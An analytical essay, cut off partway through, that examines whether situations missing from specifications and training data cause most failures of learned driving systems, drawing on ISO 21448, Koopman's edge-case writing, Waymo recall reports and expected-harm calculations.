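# Do Unspecified Situations Cause Most Failures of Learned Driving Systems?

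## How learned driving systems are specified and trained

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, without a human supervising from the driver's seat. Robotaxis, such as those Waymo runs in several American cities, are the best-known vehicles that use one. A learned driving system is an automated driving system in which engineers train perception, prediction or planning on recorded examples instead of writing rules for the behaviour.

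In ordinary software development, safety engineers are used to having a document that states what the program must do. Programmers write code to meet those requirements, and testers trace each test back to one of them. A component that is trained instead has no written requirement for most of what it does. Safety engineers disagree about how much this matters for accidents, and some think it explains most of them.

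### From the sensors to the brakes

*A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from the car-industry standards body ASAM, divides learned driving software into scene understanding (perception and behaviour prediction) and motion planning. If a pedestrian steps off a kerb between two parked cars, thirty metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h, this software has to respond before the vehicle covers that distance, which takes about 2.7 seconds.

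Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects. For the figure at the kerb, it should produce a label ("pedestrian"), a position, a speed and a measure of confidence. Prediction takes that list and assigns probabilities to what each object will do next. The pedestrian may keep walking into the lane, stop level with the parked cars or step back. Planning then picks a path and a speed for the vehicle, which here probably means braking hard.

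The planner works only from the model of the world that the earlier stages build. If perception places a pedestrian on the pavement when they are in the road, the planner will compute a path based on the wrong position, and the car may hit them. The same collision can also happen if the system detects the pedestrian correctly but predicts their movement wrongly, or predicts it correctly but brakes too late.

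To build such a module, engineers collect and label driving data, split it into training and evaluation sets, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels well enough. According to ASAM, the data would ideally include every scenario that might occur after deployment.

End-to-end systems merge the stages into a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or control commands. Engineers train the network as a whole, largely on examples of driving. Some designs keep intermediate outputs that a person can inspect, but a pure end-to-end system has no separate "pedestrian detected" signal for which anyone could set a requirement. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the approach seems to yield sophisticated behaviour with less engineering up front. He also suspects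 that a bad habit, once learned, is hard to train away, though he labels this as speculation.

### What stands in for a specification

Developers still write a good deal down, most conventionally in the operational design domain, which sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. A company might include city streets and rain but exclude snow. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that older safety practice relied on a human operator to stay within such limits, as a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has to do this itself, and it needs a reasonably safe response when conditions change mid-trip. The operational design domain limits where the robotaxi may meet the pedestrian but contains almost nothing about how to recognise one.

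Traffic law supplies a second set of requirements, on red lights, right of way and stop signs. Legislators wrote it for human drivers, and much of it relies on judgment about what is reasonable. Developers can depart from it even where it is precise. Koopman and Widen cite a US safety recall (a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect) of a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

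Scenario catalogues are a third substitute. An entry might read "pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle", with ranges for walking speed, distance and light. Test engineers sample values from those ranges to run in simulation or on a track, and define a pass criterion for each run in terms of the vehicle's response. The catalogue is used to test the network's behaviour, which the network must learn from another source.

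A learned driving system learns to recognize pedestrians from data, because nobody can write a complete definition of "pedestrian". The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary's "a person going on foot" and suggests that "person" may be closer to what the engineers intend. The car must also stop for somebody in a wheelchair, who is not on foot. But "person" is no easier to define for a machine that receives an array of pixels. One could instead define a pedestrian as anything with legs, a torso, arms and a head, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that nobody can specify "leg" or "torso" in terms of pixels either. The paper calls this a grounding problem. A specification language closer to images helps somewhat, and researchers have used models built from deformable body parts to detect pedestrians. According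 to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), there is evidence that rules can specify such categories only in part, and that the rest requires examples.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes training data as "a large indirect part of the design specification". If every pedestrian in the recordings walks upright in daylight, the engineers have in effect specified a detector of upright pedestrians in daylight, whatever they intended. Koopman reports that his team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had trained it on neither rainy days nor construction zones. No engineer had told the system to ignore people in yellow, but few would have thought to require that it detect them.

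Engineers sometimes write requirements for the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out those for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. It groups them under four headings (the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate) and traces them to the safety requirements they serve. The training data leaves out heavy snowfall, which lies outside SMIRK's operational design domain, and no image may contain more than one pedestrian. The developers therefore deliberately excluded scenes such as two people stepping off the kerb together, and documented that decision.

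*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* gives an example of a more numerical specification. One table sets how the data should be distributed across object types and environments, and another, a confusion matrix, sets how often the trained model may mistake one type for another. These tables constrain only averages, so a detector can meet its permitted rate of missed pedestrians and still miss a particular pedestrian at the kerb. In 2019, the paper found no standard or widely accepted process for designing training data.

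Developers can also keep written requirements for part of the vehicle's software. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) suggest separating the most complex autonomy functions from simpler safety functions that monitor them. Established software safety methods could then apply to the safety functions, but certifying the complex algorithms remains a significant challenge.

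### ISO 21448 and the triggering condition

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software defect. Koopman and Widen observe that it implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. This assumption fails in the case of the pedestrian at the kerb, because every component can work as built while the network fails to detect the pedestrian.

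ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It concerns risk from two types of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or fault in the requirements. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range or a classifier that is not accurate enough.

Under the standard, engineers sort scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. At the kerb, for example, a pedestrian in clear daylight whom the vehicle handles well is a known scenario that is not hazardous. If tests have shown that the vehicle detects pedestrians late against a low sun, that scenario is known and hazardous. A pedestrian whose costume hides the outline of the body may be a hazardous scenario that no developer has thought of.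 The fourth area contains the countless other scenes that developers have not considered but that would cause no trouble.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) states that developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the overall goal as minimizing the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, and counts sixteen methods that the standard suggests for estimating the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen are wary of the underlying premise that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment.

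In the standard, the size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One known hazard that a fleet encounters every evening could injure more people than a thousand unknown hazards that it encounters once a decade each.

A triggering condition connects a scenario to a failure. ISO 21448, as quoted in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), defines it as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition activates an insufficiency, a component produces a wrong output, the vehicle behaves hazardously, and harm follows if somebody is in the way. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed pedestrian would be the pedestrian together with whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.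 Test engineers then combine triggering conditions with operational situations to make new test scenarios, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025).

A triggering condition can be an ordinary situation. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) works through the example of a cruise-control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The triggering condition is a slower car ahead on a curved road, which every driver meets and any engineer could have named in advance. An engineer can therefore accept all of ISO 21448's vocabulary without accepting that unforeseen situations cause most failures. The definitions do not establish whether gaps in specification or limits of performance do more harm.

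### Where the claim comes from

The belief that gaps in specification do more harm predates learned driving and comes largely from work on spacecraft. In 1993 Robyn Lutz published a study of 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes. According to a later summary of the same title, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as related to safety. She then traced errors back in three steps, from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the flaw in the development process that had made the mistake likely.

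About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) were behavioural, meaning the function existed but did the wrong thing. The main human mistake behind these faults, and behind omitted operations and wrong limits, was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Errors without safety consequences were more closely related to the design phase.

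This is good evidence that requirements matter, but it is narrower than later citations suggest. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Many of the others involved existing requirements that someone had misread or written loosely. Testers caught these errors on two spacecraft, so the percentages are not percentages of accidents.

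In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson studied five accidents from the late 1990s. She concluded that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and elsewhere, involve flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. The software does what its designers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe. Her clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander, whose touchdown sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers understood this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the programmers did not account for it. The software most likely treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines at 40 metres, so the craft hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

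Two of the five cases were not simply situations that nobody had specified. A Milstar satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a file. The developers of the Mars Climate Orbiter said that their interface specification required metric units, and that a conversion factor had dropped out when they replaced an equation. Leveson reasonably treats both as failures of process and documentation. The "hard data" that she cites for the general claim is Lutz's study. NASA (2013) adds some support, describing an internal review that traced most of 130 root causes to inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, put the proportion a little more cautiously, at many if not most software-related accidents, and ask how anyone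 will assure that components built with AI meet their safety requirements.

The argument about learned driving rests on an analogy with spacecraft. Leveson's programmers correctly implemented a faulty requirement, and on this view, engineers who train a network on incomplete data get a system that faithfully reflects that incomplete data. Because little driving logic is still written by hand, the remaining failures should occur in situations that the requirements and recordings don't cover, and traffic produces so many kinds of rare event that some will always be left out. Koopman calls these edge cases "the core problem" of autonomous vehicle safety. The analogy is weakest in assuming that a trained network faithfully reflects its data. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* grants that a trained model is correct with respect to its training set, but only up to the limits of the model and the learning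 algorithm. Given those limits, a network may still miss a pedestrian of a kind common in its training data. Engineers also disagree about whether an unspecified situation is one that nobody had named or merely one with too few examples in the data. Under either definition, the claim is that a learned driving system's accidents come mainly from situations missing from its specifications and datasets.

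## What counts as an unspecified situation

Engineers have no agreed name for unspecified situations. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, reports that a unified definition of "edge case" is hard to find, and *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) reports the same problem with "corner case". Some writers use "edge case" for a situation with one parameter at an extreme, such as very low visibility, and "corner case" for a combination of conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a car that brakes suddenly. Many others use the terms interchangeably.

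Writers use "unspecified situation" for at least four different conditions. The situation may be absent from the written requirements, absent from or rare in the training data, unforeseen by anyone, or outside the operational design domain. *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating corner cases, equates two of these by defining "outside the operating parameters" in machine learning as not part of the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) points out that an earlier taxonomy classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant supervision operate only in traffic jams.

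### Four conditions that can come apart

ISO (2022) illustrates a gap in specification with an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the specification omits it. This fairly describes software written to a list of signs. But if a network is trained on recordings from streets where the sign stands, those recordings may show it thousands of times, and the network may respond correctly even though no engineer specified the sign. The authority that put up the sign foresaw it, and the street can lie well inside the operational design domain. The developers may even know about the omission, since ISO notes that a gap can be known or unknown at any given time.

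Koopman's 2026 essay gives an example in which only the data are missing. Suppose engineers have recorded driving on dry days and on rainy days. The recordings form two clusters when plotted by road condition, and a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped would lie between them. The trained system might arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. But every driver knows damp roads, a domain that includes both dry and wet weather presumably includes them, and a requirement to keep a safe stopping distance on any permitted surface would cover them. Koopman contrasts this with ice or flooding, which lies far from both clusters and leaves the system nothing to extrapolate from.

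The people in yellow whom his team's early system missed are a similar case. He explains that such a system may classify anything yellow as a road sign. A requirement to avoid pedestrians applied to these people too, and a rain jacket is easy to foresee. He also gives the example of dry roads made slippery by spilled oil or sand. Such roads are part of normal driving, but each kind is so rare that a large sample can miss it. In 2018 he had already used a calculation to argue that the combined risk from such rare situations is too large to ignore.

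Training data can include situations that nobody foresaw. Engineers who train an end-to-end network on bulk recordings do not watch every hour of them, so the network probably learns from scenes that no employee has considered. Koopman describes coming upon a person at the roadside and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of the road. He slowed because something looked wrong, then worked out that the dog was straining against a cable leash he could not see. A scenario catalogue is unlikely to include that scene. But a general rule against hitting people and animals would still apply, the road was an ordinary one, and a camera car could have recorded something similar by chance.

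Whether a situation counts as unforeseen also depends on who is asked. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* adopts an older definition, a "non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location", which leaves open who would have to predict it. In November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police zigzag across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan treats this as a novel situation for the software and recalls that the manoeuvre confused him too when he first moved to California, although it is an established procedure for the highway patrol.

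Novelty also differs from rarity. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* includes a definition in which "novel" means a new addition to the driving environment, whether or not it is rare. A new type of rental scooter is novel in the week it arrives and may be common a month later.

That leaves situations outside the operational design domain. ISO specifies that "designed" in that phrase means "specified", so excluding snow from the domain requires naming it. A company can also change the domain's boundary without changing its data. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo describes an empty car that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the system's "approved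 scope of operation", excluding conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. By the time those conditions were outside the domain, Waymo had foreseen them and written them down.

California's freeways show even more clearly that a place can be outside a system's domain but still covered by its data. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, though the cars kept running on surface streets (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, so it could still record freeways (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Strictly speaking, a regulator's ban limits where a system may drive, not what engineers designed it for.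 That difference hardly matters for deciding whether a freeway is an "unspecified" place, because Waymo had driven on freeways for some time and knew a great deal about them.

### Ordinary things in a new combination

Sometimes every object in a scene is familiar and only the arrangement is new. Koopman's example uses a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, which any good dataset contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The pixels differ little between the two scenes. A high-visibility vest, cones or the position of the pole's base would help to tell them apart, but the cones may be round a corner. Koopman also asks whether a large stop sign on the T-shirt of a student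 at a street corner would make the sign detector overrule the pedestrian detector.

If every new combination counts as a new situation, almost any scene qualifies when described in enough detail. Forty yes-or-no attributes (raining, bus present, pedestrian on the left and so on) allow about a trillion combinations. No dataset covers more than a small fraction of them, so many uneventful trips would count as a series of unspecified situations. Koopman's example suggests a sensible limit, which is to count a combination only when it changes the correct behaviour. The worker's sign qualifies because the correct behaviour differs from what the same objects call for in their usual arrangement. A red car passing a blue bus in drizzle may be missing from the data too, but the colours don't affect how to drive past it.

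One recall seems to fall on the worker's side of that limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo describes a tow truck in Phoenix pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup was partly in the next lane and did not track behind the truck. The driving system predicted the pickup's motion wrongly, and a Waymo car touched it. A second Waymo car did the same several minutes later. Pickups and tow trucks are common, but this pickup did not move as its position behind the truck would suggest. Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare".

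Whether such an arrangement counts as missing from the data can depend on the network as well as the recordings. Schmidt and colleagues write that a familiar object in a strange place behaves like an unknown object if the network's judgment depends on location, but is not a corner case if the network ignores location. Two companies with identical recordings could therefore disagree about whether a sofa on a motorway is new to their systems.

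### Koopman's definition, and whether it is true by definition

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data or missing from it. This includes rare objects, rare events, rare combinations of common things, and common objects that the training environment lacked. For example, a heavy parka may be an edge case for a network trained only in summer. The definition does not depend on how common the situation is in the world or whether a person would find it odd. Koopman grants that it is fair to ask whether the company should have dealt with the situation earlier, but he treats that as a separate question.

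A wide definition is useful in practice because it removes an excuse for dismissing incidents. Koopman complains that companies call an embarrassing incident an "edge case" to suggest that it is unimportant. He wants each one to prompt a response on the road and another in engineering.

Koopman then writes that if an autonomous vehicle makes a mistake and no equipment is defective, "it has by definition encountered an edge case", namely something on which it was under-trained. This does not follow from the definition he has just given. Under-representation is a fact about the dataset, and in principle someone with access could count the examples before any crash happened. Koopman instead infers it from the mistake itself. That inference assumes that a network never errs on situations its data represent well, which is either a strong empirical claim or a decision to call every error "under-training".

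If any situation in which a driving system errs is unspecified by definition, no ordinary error (a mistake in a situation that is both named and common) can be evidence against the claim that unspecified situations cause most failures. Suppose a fleet regularly ran into parked cars on sunny afternoons, after training on millions of parked cars in sunshine. Under this definition, each collision would count as proof that the fleet had been under-trained on parked cars. An investigator could report, without reading any accident files, that unspecified situations caused 100% of failures other than equipment defects.

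Schmidt and colleagues give a version of the definition that avoids this. Let D be the set of sensor readings with their labels that the network trained on, and let P_D be the distribution of that set. A new reading x with the true label y is then a corner case if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0.

They divide such cases into two types. In a semantic corner case, the scene as a whole looks normal but part of it contains something new, with a new label. In a co-variate corner case, the label is known but the whole input has shifted. They give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset that contains no aeroplanes or bad weather. For this network, an aeroplane would be a semantic corner case and a foggy street would be a co-variate one.

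The formula does not refer to mistakes, so the network can fail on a reading that is not a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues list "risky" scenarios that the training data include but that can still end in a collision. They describe a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car as risky but known. In their view, this challenges the car's behaviour more than its data coverage, because a careful driver slows down near parked cars before any pedestrian is visible.

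Taken literally, the formula gives nearly every new camera image a probability of zero under the dataset's distribution, because a new image is almost never an exact copy of one in the dataset. The formula therefore needs a measure of similarity. One method the paper tries measures how far a new image lies from its nearest training examples in the network's internal representation and compares that distance with a threshold. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a strict enough choice would turn every unfamiliar street into a corner case, but they can at least set it before a failure occurs and leave it unchanged afterwards.

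### Mistakes that more data would not explain

The simplest mistakes that Koopman's sentence seems to misdescribe are those caused by sensor noise. The scene as a car perceives it is, in ISO's words, an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". Vibration can disturb a badly mounted sensor, and a windscreen's optical properties affect the camera behind it. Even a sensor that works as intended has a limited range and some random error. A car might therefore detect the same pedestrian at the same kerb on 999 evenings and miss them on the next, without any defect in the equipment or gap in the data.

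Networks also make some errors on inputs that are well represented in their training data. Suppose a detector has trained on millions of pedestrians in clear daylight and misses one in every 100,000. A fleet that passes a million such pedestrians a day would miss ten a day. Some prediction errors are unavoidable however much data a company collects, because a pedestrian who is about to step into the road can look exactly like one who is about to wait.

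The system may also recognise an object correctly but give it the wrong importance. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole, a very common roadside object, at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this could happen when the perception system gave a pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed its cars' entry into freeway construction zones partly to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards. If engineers weigh one kind of harm wrongly against another, more recordings will not by themselves change the weighting.

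The pole is a weaker counterexample than it looks, though, because the system may have learned its damage scores from data that contained few poles inside an alley's driveable area. Waymo did not report how the low score arose.

Koopman answers expected objections in a footnote, where he says he believes the statement is true and thinks the objections are really about "whether it is possible to improve the training". Better training can sometimes help. An engineer who investigates the ten missed pedestrians may find that eight were half hidden by low sun, a condition that was rare in the recordings. Errors that look random across a large category are often concentrated in a small part of it, and "under-trained" is then an accurate and useful diagnosis.

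The reply concedes too much to work as a general defence. If some errors would remain after any feasible amount of training, then missing examples did not cause them, and calling them edge cases only renames them. Koopman himself reports that retraining may fail to fix a problem, citing an unsuccessful effort to teach Waymo cars to stop for school buses. By his definition, a vehicle that still makes the mistake after retraining is still under-trained. But under the formula from Schmidt and colleagues, examples stop being corner cases once they are added to the dataset, so a network that still gets them wrong is making some other kind of error.

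### A narrow reading and a test for it

To test the claim, we need to define an unspecified situation without reference to whether a failure occurred. There are two ways to do this. On the broad reading, it is any situation that is missing from the training data or too rare in it, whether or not someone had named it. This keeps Koopman's definition but does not infer from a mistake that the situation was unspecified. On the narrow reading, it is a kind of situation that was not named in any requirement, traffic rule or dataset category before the failure. A familiar situation is one that someone had named in advance and that is either common in driving or well represented in the data. A mistake in a familiar situation is an ordinary error.

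Many cases are hard to classify because the hazard has a name but is still unfamiliar. A developer may have few recordings of flooded roads, for example. A failure on a flooded road would count in favour of the claim under the broad reading but not under the narrow one. The narrow reading is more interesting for safety engineering, because a developer can plan for a named hazard by collecting data, writing tests or keeping the cars away from it, but can do none of these for a hazard that nobody has named.

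Three questions sort most failures:

1. Had anyone named this kind of situation, in a requirement, a traffic rule, a scenario catalogue or a dataset's list of labels?
2. Did the training data contain it in number, meaning roughly as often as situations of similar difficulty that the system handles reliably?
3. Does the fix add a category, or does it improve performance on one that already existed?

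The evidence should come from documents written before the failure, because hindsight otherwise distorts the answers in both directions. After a crash, critics find it obvious that someone should have thought of the situation, while the company can add details to its description until the situation seems unprecedented. Using the category in the older document limits both distortions. A more specific description is justified only where the added detail changes what the car should do, as it does with the worker's stop sign. The last question also requires a description of the fix, to compare with the older list of categories.

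If nobody had named the situation, the failure supports the narrow reading. If someone had named it but the data contained little of it, the failure supports only the broad reading. If it was both named and well represented in the data, the failure was an ordinary error. The type of fix is a fairly weak check on the other answers, since engineers may choose a fix because it is quick.

The utility pole case was probably an ordinary error. Waymo's fix included changing the map to match its own specifications near poles, which implies that those specifications already existed, and a software update meant to improve the response to poles. The flood recall also fails the narrow reading, because the car had detected the water as potentially impassable, so the system must already have had some category for it. The car responded by slowing down when it should have stopped, whereas Koopman uses flooding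 as his example of a situation for which a car has no basis for responding. The recall's interim remedy kept the cars away from the hazard without adding a category or improving performance. The towed pickup remains undecided. Engineers had very likely considered towed vehicles as a category, but very likely not towed vehicles that don't follow the truck, and the difference did affect how the car should predict the pickup's movement.

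### What outsiders cannot establish

Nobody outside Waymo can say how many towed pickups were in its training data, because developers keep their training sets private. Recall reports add little information. The field for the cause of the defect contains "NR", for "not reported", in the reports on the towed pickup and the utility pole, and is blank in the one on flooding. Waymo describes the remedy for the pickup only as a new software release, which could mean new training examples, a hand-written rule or a changed weight in the planner.

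The company itself may not have an exact answer. To count the hand-held stop signs in its recordings, it needs a label for them or a search tool good enough to find them without one. If its engineers never thought to distinguish hand-held stop signs from other stop signs, they would have had no reason to create the label.

On the narrow reading, an outsider can show that a situation was specified by finding one traffic rule or published test scenario that names it. To show that it was unspecified, they would have to prove that no such document exists, even in the company's private files, and a search can only fail to find one. On the broad reading, outsiders can rarely show either. They can estimate what the recordings probably contain from how common the situation is on public roads, or from how long the company had been driving in a city where it occurs. But a company may have recorded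 thousands of hours in a place and discarded most of them before training.

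## What it means for one kind of failure to dominate

Even if investigators could use a company's private files to sort every failure into a familiar or an unspecified situation, they might disagree about which kind of situation causes "most" failures, because one could be counting crashes and another injuries. They would also need to know how often the vehicles fail, since half of a small number of failures can be fewer than a tenth of a large number.

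Safety analysts often define risk as "expected harm", as Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, note. For a vehicle, expected harm per mile is a sum over kinds of situation:

H = Σₖ eₖ × pₖ × sₖ

Here the encounter rate eₖ is the number of times per mile that the vehicle meets situation k. The failure probability pₖ is the chance that the system mishandles one such encounter, and the severity sₖ is the average harm when it does. Unspecified situations dominate if their terms add up to more than half of H. Splitting "stopped car ahead" into stopped cars by day and by night doesn't change this result, because the two new terms add up to the old one.

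Werling and colleagues used a version of this formula for BMW's traffic-jam system. They split severity into the chance that the hazardous behaviour ends in a collision and the chance that the collision injures somebody. For a brief event, such as a car cutting in, they start from the number of events per hour. For a lasting situation, such as following a truck, they multiply the share of driving time it takes up by the failure rate during that time.

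### Who could measure the factors

A company can estimate an encounter rate by searching its driving logs. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) attaches tags such as "braking" and "leading vehicle" to stretches of recorded driving, then counts how often per hour the combination that defines a scenario occurs. Outsiders could do something similar with their own recordings. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a case study that took its encounter rates from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route. But someone has to define a combination of tags before it can be counted, so the tagging method gives no rate for a situation that nobody has defined.

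The encounter rate also depends on where a company sends its cars. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a San Francisco robotaxi deployment that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved towards denser streets, where the crash rate expected of human drivers was over 30% above the county's. The system's driving also affects the rate, since a car that keeps a longer gap will meet fewer emergencies caused by the car in front. Werling and colleagues think that changing the product's definition, for instance by narrowing its operating conditions, usually reduces risk more than any other measure.

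Engineers have to agree on what a failure is before they can estimate its probability. *STEAM & MoSAFE* models a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and checks for it ten times a second. A collision is possible only if the detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 frames. One missed frame is an error inside the system, but the car still stops in time.

They then need enough driving. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the calculation that ISO 21448 gives in an annex. If a system fails at a rate of exactly A per mile, it has a probability of e^(−Aτ) of covering τ miles without a failure. To keep that probability down to 5%, testers need

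τ = −ln(0.05) / A ≈ 3 / A

failure-free miles. For a limit of one failure in ten million miles, that comes to 30 million miles.

Once engineers have identified a rare triggering condition, they can shorten the test by estimating separately how often it occurs and how often the system fails when it does. For example, about 300 staged encounters without a failure would show, with the same 95% confidence, that the probability of failure per encounter is below one in a hundred, provided the staged encounters resemble real ones.

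Estimates of severity come from accident statistics and crash simulations. In the same model of a stopped vehicle, interruptions to braking that total about two seconds can cause a light touch, while more than 3.6 seconds can cause an impact above 37 km/h, which is in the highest severity class. The average harm must be calculated only from the encounters that go wrong. If a car detects less and drives faster at night, multiplying round-the-clock averages will understate the harm. Werling and colleagues recommend making cautious estimates in such cases or splitting the scenario into smaller ones.

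### A stopped car and ten thousand rare situations

The figures in this example are invented. A robotaxi fleet meets a stopped car ahead once a mile and mishandles one such encounter in ten million. The rate of ordinary errors is therefore

1 × 1/10,000,000 = one failure per ten million miles.

Traffic also contains 10,000 rare kinds of situation that nobody has named. The fleet meets each kind once in a billion miles and mishandles one encounter in a hundred. Together they produce

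10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 × 1/100 = one failure per ten million miles.

The two groups appear equally often in the crash files, so neither dominates if the failures are equally severe. Yet the system is 100,000 times more likely to fail in any one of the rare encounters than when it meets a stopped car. An engineer who watched only how the cars handled strange scenes would therefore reasonably think that these scenes were the main problem.

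Small changes to any of the numbers decide which group dominates. Unspecified situations account for two-thirds of the failures if a better detector mishandles only one stopped car in twenty million, or if the system mishandles one rare encounter in fifty instead of one in a hundred. Their share drops to a third if traffic contains 5,000 rare kinds instead of 10,000. The actual number of rare kinds is an empirical question, and in a case like this one, an error of a factor of two could reverse the conclusion.

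The example uses the narrow reading. Under the broad reading, the second group would also include named situations with few recordings, such as flooded roads. That group could then account for most of the crashes, even if the total number stayed the same.

Some safety criteria would treat the two groups differently. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a limit on how often any one scenario may cause events of a given severity. If the limit were one failure per billion miles, failures involving stopped cars would exceed it a hundredfold, while each rare kind, with one failure per hundred billion miles, would pass. The criterion would reject one source of harm and accept ten thousand others that together do as much damage. Werling and colleagues avoid this by requiring the total over all hazard scenarios to stay within the limit, but the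 total only includes listed scenarios, and they know of no method that can be said to find them all.

The two groups also differ in how hard they are to fix. Engineers would halve the total by eliminating the failures with stopped cars, but eliminating one of the rare kinds would reduce it by only one part in 20,000. To reduce the rare failures substantially, they would need a remedy that works for many kinds at once.

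### What goes into the count

Over 100 million miles, the invented fleet should have about ten failures of each type. Assume that every one of them ends in a crash, and that other drivers also run into the fleet's cars 80 times in familiar situations, mostly from behind at traffic lights. Assume as well that the cars break a traffic rule 300 times without hitting anything, 15 of those times in unspecified situations. Finally, let a crash in an unspecified situation do four times as much harm on average as an ordinary error. The same fleet then gives four different answers:

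| What the investigators count | Familiar situations | Unspecified situations | Unspecified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes the vehicle was in | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Crashes it contributed to | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Rule violations without a crash | 285 | 15 | 5% |
| Harm from crashes it contributed to, weighted by severity | 10 | 40 | 80% |

Public data in the United States come closest to the top row. Under the Standing General Order, companies must report crashes that involve driving automation to NHTSA. According to *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind, the order in 2024 covered any crash with property damage, injury or death that the automated driving system was involved in or contributed to. Investigators can learn little from many of those crashes about gaps in the system's training. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang,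 2026) analysed driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Among rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag, the driverless car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck, whereas human-driven cars strike as often as they are struck.

Counting only the crashes to which the vehicle contributed requires a judgment about each one. For example, a car that brakes abruptly for no reason may contribute to being hit from behind. The evidence comes largely from the companies, which write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang had a language model read those descriptions and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model agreed in only seven. Jang attributes the disagreement to the companies' framing, and used the contact areas for the main result.

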